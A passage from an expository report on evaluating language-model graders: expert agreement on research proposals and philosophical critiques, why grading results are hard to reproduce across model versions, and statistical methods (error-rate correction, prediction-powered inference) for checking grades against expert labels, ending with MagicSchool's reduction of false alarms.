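Giving the models the rubric, or examples of the researchers' scores and comments, had mixed results. The table shows how often five of the models matched the researchers, as a percentage of pairs.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
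|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

The rubric helped all five models, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 gained only a point or two. Adding examples to the rubric helped those two and hurt Opus 5. Kimi K3 scored 66% with both, which is three standard errors above chance. That result is more convincing than any of the 19 main scores, although it is the best of many combinations. The models' explanations suggest that the examples taught some of them the habits of individual researchers. In one explanation, the model noted that a certain researcher usually gave a 3 and disliked studies based on synthetic data. Knowing such habits can help a model predict a score without improving its judgment of research.

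Another analysis suggests that models and researchers value different things. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own importance ratings, at 0.56 to 0.83, and were almost unrelated to novelty. The researchers' preferences correlated with the models' novelty ratings at 0.36 to 0.51, but with their importance ratings at only 0.07 to 0.23. The models could therefore tell, to some extent, which proposals the researchers would find original, but gave originality little weight in their overall preferences.

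The rubric may have caused part of this difference, because it defined the bottom score as a typical language-model idea, which encouraged the researchers to reward originality. A funder could score novelty separately and decide how much weight to give it. Nobody has tested whether that would raise a model's score on TASTE.

### Does the filtering leave out the hard cases?

The filter for confident, widely spaced scores removed most of the comparisons. Strong-confidence judgments made up only 18% of them after discussion, and the two-point gap excluded most of those. One objection is that a funder can't skip the proposals its experts are unsure about, and would need help most with these. SoundnessBench is open to the same objection because it kept only papers whose reviewers gave similar scores.

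The objection is right that a grader that matched the researchers on TASTE would have shown its skill only on pairs with a fairly clear preference. It is less persuasive as a criticism of the test, because a test needs meaningful labels. On the unfiltered pairs, where the researchers agreed 53% of the time, even a perfect grader would be expected to score only 62%, and it would take hundreds of pairs to distinguish it from a guesser. The models tested so far did poorly even on the clearer cases, so the filter makes their results more damaging.

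Some disagreement also remained after the filter. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the scores from the other group of researchers contradicted the official answer. Fable 5 matched the official answer on 56% of those pairs, and on 64% of the 63 pairs where the other group agreed with the official answer.

Earlier filtering may have made the test unusually hard for models. Before the researchers saw any proposals, a grader based on Opus 4.6 discarded three of every four drafts, and a model picked the best of ten rewrites of each remaining draft. This would have removed many of the faults that models can detect and left differences that they have trouble detecting. Models might do better on proposals that come straight from applicants.

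Some readers have complained that neither the people nor the models had enough time. Each researcher had about six minutes alone with a proposal and four minutes to discuss it, while the models wrote fairly short reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time would probably have prevented some misreadings and helped them find more earlier work. It would have helped less with the 44% of disagreements that came from beliefs and values.

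The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model answered alone. Comparing the researchers' 77% with the models' 60% therefore doesn't show how well a researcher working alone would have done against the same models.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Experts may agree more easily about a smaller piece of text. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) observe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet often agree that a particular argument is important or mistaken. For example, two people who disagree about utilitarianism can both see that an objection based on infinite populations is irrelevant to someone who has only defended the theory for finite ones.

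Each item in the dataset is a text that takes a position, paired with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several aspects, including centrality (how important the attacked point is to the position) and strength (how successfully the critique attacks that point). They also rate its correctness, its clarity, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it keeps to a single issue, and then give an overall rating.

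One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports a belief. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique correctly finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, and the experts rated it between 0.95 and 1.

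Experts can agree about a critique overall while disagreeing about how strong it is and how central a point it attacks. Four experts rated an objection to approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength ratings ran from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings only from 0.27 to 0.35. The expert who gave the highest strength rating also thought the objection attacked a less central point than two of the others did. Cooper and colleagues therefore score a model on strength multiplied by centrality, instead of on either one separately. Overlapping criteria in a rubric can create disagreement that disappears when the criteria are combined.

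When experts' ratings were far apart, they discussed why and could add a revised rating, while the original stayed on record. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest model graders. Rechecking catches slips, but it may also make the models look more accurate, because she would not recheck errors that she and the models shared.

In a September 2025 version with 951 critiques, the main measure was how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with larger penalties when the expert's ratings were further apart. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model, had an error of 0.080. Models that are stronger in general usually did better, unlike on TASTE. Longer reasoning made little difference. In ten comparisons of models with and without it, the error fell in six, rose in three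 and stayed the same in one, and it never changed by more than 0.015. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and code, and that it carries over poorly to philosophy.

A grader could do well on this dataset by recognising writing style instead of judging quality, because many of the weak critiques came from language models and the long ones that the team wrote itself are almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this by training a model on the ratings. Most of the improvement was in spotting weak critiques, which were often written by models. The trained model kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, so style alone doesn't explain the improvement.

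### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings. It is the largest part of an index that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed with Anthropic. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) gives LMCA a weight of 60%. Two other tests count for 20% each:

- ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are logically consistent. For example, it should not consider "A and B" more likely than A alone.
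- DTBench consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them on how to act when someone can predict the choice in advance.

The experts' ratings contain errors, and a grader would have to reproduce those errors to score 100 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimate that an ideal grader would score about 85. A grader can score 100 on the other two tests, so the highest achievable score on the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

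Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports the LMCA score as a correlation between the models' ratings and the experts'. If an ideal grader's correlation with one expert is 0.85, and experts' errors are independent, two experts' ratings should correlate at about 0.85², or 0.72. That would be much closer agreement than the TASTE researchers reached before filtering, though a correlation and a share of matching preferences are different measures.

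Several things could explain the difference. Judging a critique requires less guessing about how an experiment would turn out. The critiques also range from worthless to excellent, whereas most TASTE proposals were similar in quality. The LMCA raters are also a small group who designed the rubric together, so they may share assumptions that other philosophers would reject. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate about 50 critiques independently and then discuss them for seven to eight hours in total. A fully independent group of experts would be a stronger test.

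A model can score high on the whole index without being a good judge of arguments. A model whose beliefs were consistently mistaken could get full marks on ACCoRD, and Fable 5 already answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. The LMCA score is therefore worth checking separately when choosing a grader for technical writing. Even a high LMCA score may not predict how well a model grades research proposals, since Opus 5 led the index but scored 51% on TASTE.

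### Using results in place of opinions

When experts disagree about facts, researchers can sometimes test models against an outcome instead of the experts' opinions. *TastyBench*, a 2025 study, asked models to predict which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but the study concludes that citation speed is probably a flawed measure of research quality. A paper on a fashionable subject can attract citations without being good.

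Experimental results are a more direct measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the score of the best human expert on the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

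This result is compatible with the low scores on TASTE. In TasteVal the problem is fixed and the model learns from each experiment before designing the next, whereas a grader on TASTE has to judge a plan before anyone has tried it, and also judge whether the problem is worth studying. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Experiments can show which of two designs works better, but the choice of question depends partly on what the researchers value.

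## Why published grading results are hard to repeat

Suppose a paper reports that a grader preferred system A to system B on 62% of documents, and another team wants to check the result. The team can recalculate the 62% from the grader's stored responses, run the same grader again, or see whether a different grader also prefers A. These three levels of reproduction require different materials, and a failure at each level means something different.

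### Re-analysis, rerunning and regrading

Re-analysis recalculates the published figures from stored responses. It needs the raw text of every response, the program that extracts the verdicts, the rule for combining them and any expert labels. It doesn't run any model, so the figures should match exactly. A mismatch points to an error in the code or a gap in the records. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests graders on whether documents are up to date, rescored all its stored responses, and every score matched.

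Rerunning a grading study means sending the same documents to the same grader, which requires the documents, the full prompt, the settings and access to the model. Some verdicts will change between runs, so a rerun succeeds if its result falls within the grader's usual variation, which readers can check only if the paper reports that variation. A larger difference suggests that the model has changed or that the paper left something out. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* repeated some of its requests after changing how it called the models. The new scores differed on 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 items, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's and none of Gemma 4's, and no conclusion changed.

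Regrading means having a different grader score the same documents. It doesn't require the original model, but the team needs the documents, the rubric and a testable conclusion, such as "A is better than B". If the two graders disagree about the conclusion, it depends on the choice of grader, though this doesn't show which one is right. Agreement supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because different models can share a bias, as the three that marked the British psychology essays did.

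Attempts to rerun a study often fail because code or data is missing or unusable, before randomness in the model's output can matter. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 conference papers that used language models for software tasks. Only 18 used OpenAI models and supplied code and data that looked complete, and the materials for 13 of those turned out to be unusable. The other five ran, but none could be fully reproduced, and only two seemed partly reproducible. These papers were not about grading, but they depended on hosted models in the same way.

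### What gets lost

A model's name may not identify which version was used. Bellibatlu and colleagues list the exact name they sent to the provider for each of their 25 graders and describe all of them as pinned, meaning fixed to one version. One name, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, contains a date, but another, claude-sonnet-4-5, does not. A reader can't tell from an undated name whether it is pinned or an alias, which the provider can switch to a newer version. The list also gives the company that ran each model, since hosts can run the same model in different number formats.

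Researchers who pin a model version still have to trust the provider not to change it. OpenAI says it won't make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well it keeps this promise. To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every model grade the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection. The model that the provider withdrew failed on all 12.

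Even the people running a grader may not know its settings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* ran three of its four graders through a service that chose the temperature and seed without reporting them. Providers also may not apply a setting that researchers request, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded, for each call, whether they had asked the provider to turn off reasoning and whether it had done so.

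The prompt includes everything the grader is given, and parts that look irrelevant can affect the grades. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a grader checked answers to questions about recordings. The rubric didn't mention the transcript, so the team tried removing it from the prompt, and agreement with human grading fell from 94% to 90%. The test had only 93 answers, so the drop could be due to chance. But if the paper had printed only the rubric, someone repeating the work would not have known to include the transcript.

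A program also needs a rule for responses without a readable verdict. Asking the grader in the speech study to reason step by step left nearly a fifth of responses without one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes how such a rule cast doubt on one of its own experiments, in which two models debated which of two answers was better. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program had recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. If many of the small model's first verdicts were unreadable, the recorded starting accuracy was too low and the debate raised accuracy by less than reported. The program had not saved the raw responses, so this can't be checked.

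The documents and labels need to be versioned too. The speech study found two faulty reference answers when it checked its grader's apparent mistakes. Sunkavalli could not republish the English essays because the rules of the competition they came from forbid it. The released data instead list scores by essay number and include a program that checks whether another team has exactly the same file.

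### The same answers with and without the working

*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a result depends on what the grader is given and which documents are included in the average. MARO is an AI system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports in five stages, from planning the search to checking the finished answer. The paper compared it with a simpler system that retrieves passages once and then writes an answer. The test had 100 questions, ten of which could not be answered from the reports. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, graded correctness from 0 to 2 at temperature zero. It received a reference answer, the relevant passages, the system's answer, the sources the system had found and a record of the system's working.

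To isolate the effect of the working, Khoeurn and colleagues graded the same 100 MARO answers again without the record of the final checking stage. The score stayed the same for 95 answers, and the other five all scored higher when the grader could see the record. The average on the 90 answerable questions was 1.544 with the record and 1.500 without it. Ordinary variation between gradings may explain some of this. If scores were equally likely to change in either direction, all five would move the same way one time in 16, so the evidence for an effect is suggestive but not strong.

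A second test removed all of each system's working and its own list of sources. It also used a different server, which may have run the model differently, so the test can't show which change mattered. The table gives MARO's lead over the simpler system. The human rows cover one set of answers, and the other rows are averages over three sets.

| Quality and grading method | Questions | MARO's lead | 95% interval |
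|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, working shown | all 100 | +0.060 | −0.080 to +0.200 |
| Correctness, working shown | 90 answerable | +0.141 | +0.015 to +0.274 |
| Correctness, answer only | all 100 | −0.010 | −0.157 to +0.130 |
| Correctness, human graders | all 100 | +0.117 | −0.023 to +0.258 |
| Completeness, answer only | 90 answerable | +0.226 | +0.115 to +0.344 |
| Completeness, human graders | 90 answerable | +0.367 | +0.250 to +0.491 |

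Removing the working turned MARO's small lead into a tiny deficit, but both intervals include zero, so neither result shows that one system is more correct. The choice of questions mattered more. The simpler system got full marks on the ten unanswerable questions by declining to answer them, while MARO usually offered a related figure. Leaving those questions out more than doubled MARO's lead and made it statistically significant. A paper that reported only "average correctness" could have found either a significant lead or no clear difference, depending on which questions it included.

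Khoeurn and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the answers and whether the average used one set of answers or all three. Across 24 combinations, MARO's lead in correctness ranged from −0.121 to +0.233, and its interval lay above zero in only four. Its lead in completeness, which they tested in 12 combinations, was significant in all of them. Regrading therefore supports the claim that MARO's answers are more complete but not that they are more correct.

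Khoeurn and colleagues handled missing verdicts in a way that sets a good example for other studies. In the tests with a second answer-writing model, the grader failed to return a valid verdict on 5 of 600 answers. All five were MARO's answers to two unanswerable questions, on which the simpler system had full marks, so ignoring them might have distorted the comparison. Khoeurn and colleagues instead filled in the lowest possible scores and then the highest. MARO trailed by 0.137 points with the lowest scores and 0.103 with the highest, and the interval around each difference included zero, so the missing verdicts could not have changed the conclusion.

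### When a newer model replaces the grader

Providers eventually retire the original model, and a team that wants to continue has to use a newer one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested two kinds of upgrade on four sets of human judgments. One moved to larger Qwen3 models, in steps from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other moved through four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. In three of the sets, the model graders chose the better of two texts, and the study tested whether each step changed their accuracy.

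Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B brought a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and only on two of the three sets. On LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a broader set, accuracy was 78% with 1.7 billion parameters and 77% with 32 billion. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

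Despite that result, the MiniMax releases may have given different verdicts, because new errors can offset corrected ones. Two releases that are each right on 85% of pairs could disagree on as many as 30% of them.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, checked individual grades as well as averages. They had 23 models grade how well passages answered search queries, from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human grades. They used the same two prompts throughout. With one, the model gave a single grade. With the other, it rated how well the passage answered each of several questions, and a program derived the grade from those ratings. The table shows how often the models' grades exactly matched the human ones on the 2019 collection.

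| Upgrade | Single grade | List of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 42.7% → 46.7% | 44.8% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

These changes are much larger than the variation between runs. When Yu and colleagues graded the 2019 passages three times with each Gemini Flash release, the share of exact matches had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points.

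Most of GPT-5 mini's 20-point drop seems to come from a shift in its cutoffs between grades. It still ordered the passages almost as well as GPT-4o mini, with a correlation with the human grades of 0.56, compared with 0.61. A team would have to notice the shift, but could then correct much of it with a few labelled documents.

A model upgrade can improve average accuracy and still introduce new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, yet with the single-grade prompt it got 5.7% of the cases wrong that the older version had graded correctly. Validating a prompt on one release therefore doesn't validate it for the next, even within the same model family.

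A team can detect a change in harshness by keeping a fixed set of documents and grading them with both releases. Sunkavalli estimated that 20 essays would be enough to detect four of the five version changes in that study at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm in about one test in 20. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays to detect. On average, recalibrating the new release on 100 human-marked essays removed the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, though a single recalibration would typically be off by 6.6 points. The team should also count how many individual verdicts differ.

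### What papers report

Two reviews counted how often research papers give the details needed to rerun a study. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) covered papers from three leading software conferences since 2022. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covered radiology papers from late 2022 to the end of 2024.

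| Detail reported | Software engineering (286 papers) | Radiology (246 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 16% | 28% |
| Full prompt | 70% | 41% |
| At least one setting | 70% | 17% |
| Date of access | – | 36% |
| Number of attempts per question | – | 23% |

The figures for settings aren't comparable, because the software review counted any setting, including length limits, while the radiology review counted only settings that affect randomness. Both reviews cover language models in general, not just graders. Still, at most 17% of the radiology papers reported everything in the table.

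Suh and colleagues found no improvement in reporting after a checklist appeared in July 2024. The share of papers that included their full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is weak evidence against checklists, because researchers had probably finished many of the later papers before the checklist came out.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. Of those published in 2025, 46% used a language-model grader but only 16% compared one with human judgments, so about a third of the papers that used graders checked them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used graders. None tested whether the grades stayed stable over time, and 27 relied entirely on GPT models, so their results may be hard to repeat when those models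 are upgraded or retired.

Full reporting takes little space. In an appendix, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists its graders' settings, its prompt templates, the names and access dates of the closed models, and the standard deviation between repeated runs.

### Open-weight or hosted graders

A team can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely, so no provider can change or withdraw it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) chose the open Qwen3-32B as its main grader partly for this reason. Qwen's rankings correlated at about 0.88 with those of the hosted GPT-4.1 mini and the larger open Llama 3.3 70B. The three graders therefore behave alike, but their rankings could still be wrong. To repeat a result, a team also needs to record the software, hardware and number format it used.

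Newer open models need the same checks as newer hosted ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a search for a newer model that fitted on one server to replace Qwen3-235B, a grader that needed four. Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well on all three benchmarks used. But Qwen3.5-35B, also newer than the original, scored 10 points lower on RewardBench 2, and about half of that gap came from questions with several equally good answers. Unlike users of a hosted grader, the Apertus developers could have kept the old model if no newer one had been good enough.

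The main argument for hosted graders is accuracy. On the Belgian trigonometry exam, for example, the hosted Gemini 3.8 Flash gave marks much closer to the human marks than the open GLM-5.3 Flash did. Validity should come before repeatability, because rerunning a poor grader only repeats its errors. Where a hosted model agrees with experts clearly more than an open one does, a team can use it for the main result, save every response and have an open model regrade the same documents. Other researchers can then re-analyse the saved responses and rerun the open grader after the hosted one is no longer available. If the two sets of grades lead to different conclusions, the team will know before publication that its result depends on the grader.

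### A short reporting list

| What to report | The failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, host and dates of use | An undated name may later point to another release, and a provider may withdraw the model |
| All settings, with unknown defaults marked as unknown | A service chose the temperature and seed for three graders without reporting them |
| The full prompt and everything else the grader saw | Agreement fell when the speech study left out a transcript that its rubric never mentioned |
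| Raw responses, the number of unreadable ones and the rule for handling them | Nobody can tell how much of the 31.7-point gain came from debate |
| Which documents enter the average | MARO's lead in correctness was significant only without the unanswerable questions |
| The documents and labels, or a way to verify an identical copy | Two reference answers in the speech study were wrong |
| Variation between repeated runs | Without it, a rerun can't separate ordinary flips from a changed model |
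| Scores on a fixed set of documents for each model version | GPT-5 mini matched the human grades far less often than GPT-4o mini with the same prompt |

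## Checking grades at scale, and working without a checking system

Experts can't read every document that a grader handles, but reading a well-chosen sample is enough to estimate how often the grader errs and to correct its totals. A checking system repeats this regularly, because a single test before launch can't detect later changes.

### The steps of a checking system

Suppose a foundation uses a grader to pass or fail 10,000 progress reports a year.

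1. Staff draw a random sample of, say, 200 reports. Reports that drew complaints or looked odd would give a distorted picture of the rest.
2. Experts label the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. This is the expensive step (TASTE needed about an hour of expert time for each usable pair of proposals).
3. The team compares the labels with the verdicts to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.
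4. It uses these error rates, or the labels directly, to correct the overall pass rate.
5. It sends doubtful reports to people, such as those close to the pass mark or those on which repeated runs disagree.
6. It repeats the check whenever the model, the prompt, the rubric or the kind of report changes, and also on a schedule, because a provider can change a model without notice.

In steps 5 and 6, the team can't simply add the labels from doubtful reports to the random sample, because doubtful reports are not typical. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to weight each label by one over the report's chance of selection. If experts read half of the doubtful reports and 5% of the others, each doubtful one counts as 2 reports and each of the others as 20. The team also has to keep reading some reports that the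 grader scored with high confidence, because a consistent bias produces high-confidence mistakes.

Frequent checks in step 6 raise the risk of false alarms. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 weeks is 64%, even if nothing has changed. GLIDE, open-source software from Merad and colleagues, uses wider limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm low however often the team checks. Its alarm is based on the average over the whole history, so it reacts slowly to a new problem after a long stable period. Using only recent weeks makes it react faster.

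### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

A grader's pass rate mixes good documents that it passed correctly with bad ones that it passed by mistake:

share passed = share good × sensitivity + share bad × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the share of good documents gives

share good = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 70% of documents, and a check shows that it passes 90% of good ones and rejects 60% of bad ones. The true share of good documents is then (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%. Of 1,000 documents, 600 are good, and the grader passes 540 of them. It also passes 160 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 700. The correction gives the right share of good documents but doesn't identify which 160 of the 700 passes are wrong.

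Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The interval depends heavily on the formula's denominator, Youden's J. In the example J is 0.5, so the formula doubles any error in the numerator.

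They also give an unusually easy example, in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The grader passes 30% of documents, which is exactly what it would pass if every document were bad. The corrected share of good documents is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upward. In the 70% example, an interval 10 points wide would require about 900 labels.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in use. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study used these rates to correct the model's totals on 65,704 pairs. A grader with these error rates would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, so the study treats any lower figure from the model as zero, which makes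 the method unsuitable for measuring something rare.

The formula also fails when a grader flags no problems, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes one batch of conversations in which the grader flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Reusing old error rates is another risk. Suppose the grader in the example has given system A a 70% pass rate, corrected to 60%. System B is better, with 65% good answers, but the grader passes only 80% of those because B writes in a less familiar style. B's pass rate is then 66%, and correcting it with the error rates measured on A gives 52%. B is actually 5 points ahead of A, but it appears 4 points behind before the correction and 8 points behind after it.

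Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two graders checked two small models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one, and its confidence interval did not reveal the error. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before comparing them, which removes most of the saving from reusing error rates.

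### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine grades with a few expert labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It starts from the average machine grade on all documents and adds the average difference between expert and machine on the labelled ones:

estimate = average machine grade + average of (expert label − machine grade)

Suppose experts label 200 random documents from the earlier example and pass 120 of them, while the grader passes 140. The average difference is −20/200, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 70% − 10%, or 60%. A poor grader makes the differences vary more, which widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

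A refined version, PPI++, gives the machine grades less weight when they are less informative. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a team can get practically the same result without special software by looking at the passes and fails separately. In the labelled sample, 108 of the 140 passes are good (77%), as are 12 of the 60 fails (20%). The share of good documents across the whole collection is therefore 0.70 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 60%.

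The next table compares the methods on this example, using 200 random labels and enough machine grades that their sampling error is negligible.

| Method | Estimated share of good documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grades alone | 70% | almost no width, but 10 points too high |
| Expert labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Correction for known error rates | 60% | ±10.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6.4 points |
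| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.7 points |

The error-rate correction does worse here than ignoring the grader, because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and not to estimate the share of good documents directly. It is more useful when the labelled documents are not a random sample of the ones being graded. For example, if last year's labelled set was half good and half bad, the correction still works as long as the grader's error rates have stayed the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased in this situation. A team that can draw a fresh random sample should normally use PPI++. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formulas for the plain version's error.

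The gain over expert labels alone depends on the correlation r between machine grades and expert labels. With plentiful machine grades,

value of n labels = n / (1 − r²)

In the example r is 0.53, so 200 labels are worth 280. Merad and colleagues tested the methods on R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had marked 52.5% of the conversations as risky and the rest as safe, while a model grader marked 65.5% as risky. The researchers hid all but 100 expert labels, estimated the share of risky conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlation was 0.59, and the 100 labels were worth between 143 and 157. Intervals from the model's grades alone were narrower but missed the true value.

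These savings are useful but modest. Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. Graders are most tempting for assessing new models, but a new model may be better than its grader, so a team may still need at least half of the expert labels.

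The method needs adjusting when the reported score covers a different unit from the one people label. In web search, for example, people judge single documents, but the score describes a whole page of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to this case and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems.

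### Rare failures at MagicSchool

A random sample works poorly when the team is looking for something rare. If one message in 1,000 contains a serious failure, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the team learns nothing about the grader's ability to catch serious failures.

When failures are rare, most flags can also be wrong, even if the grader has high specificity. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages contain a failure. A grader that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages (99% specificity) raises 1,089 flags for people to read, and only 8% are right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% instead, 47% of its flags would be right.

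*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and students. Its graders examine responses after the fact, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a truncated answer. Analysts then read the flags and decide whether to change the product. Over six months the graders raised 140,000 flags in 2.5 million checks, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. A provider's upgrade of the grading model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not changed.

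The company made three changes to 21 graders. Sixteen of them now use repeated runs, between three and five, and flag a response only if it fails every run. The runs stop as soon as the response passes one, which keeps the cost down. The company also chose the model separately for each grader and softened most of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive failures count. For instance, the old rubric for excessive praise failed any response with three praising phrases close together, even if the response also gave the student specific corrections.

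Requiring a response to fail every run before it counts as a failure removes inconsistent flags. A harmless response that fails half the time has a 3% chance of failing five runs in a row. But a real failure that the grader catches 90% of the time is caught in all five runs only 59% of the time, so the rule also misses some real failures. MagicSchool keeps split verdicts in a separate list and warns that the rule would not suit a system that has to block harmful messages immediately.

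The results come from 2,482 test conversations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 49% |

Two graders, one for shallow answers and one for typical AI phrasing, had raised about 61% of the original flags, so fixing a few bad rubrics probably accounts for much of the improvement. The grader for reading level went from flagging 11.3% of the conversations to none with a single run, which shows that repetition isn't always necessary. Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately.

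Of the 43 correct flags, 30 came from the graders for malformed and truncated responses. The other 19 graders raised 58 flags, of which 13 (22%) were correct. That rate is still far better than before, but an analyst looking for subtler problems will mostly read false alarms.

To check that the new graders had not become too lenient, the team assembled 570 blatant failures, which language models helped to generate and people reviewed one by one. The graders caught all of them. However, some graders were tested on as few as 12 cases, and a grader that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The test also covered only blatant failures. The share of ordinary failures that the graders miss is unknown because nobody labelled the unflagged conversations.

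All the test conversations were synthetic, because serious failures were too rare in real traffic. The team tuned the graders on the same 2,482 conversations that produced the 49%, without a held-out set. The figure may be lower on new conversations, and lower still in real traffic if failures are rarer there. People reviewed every flag in the second audit, but fixed rules settled many of the flags in the first, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

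### Tools from RAND and Google

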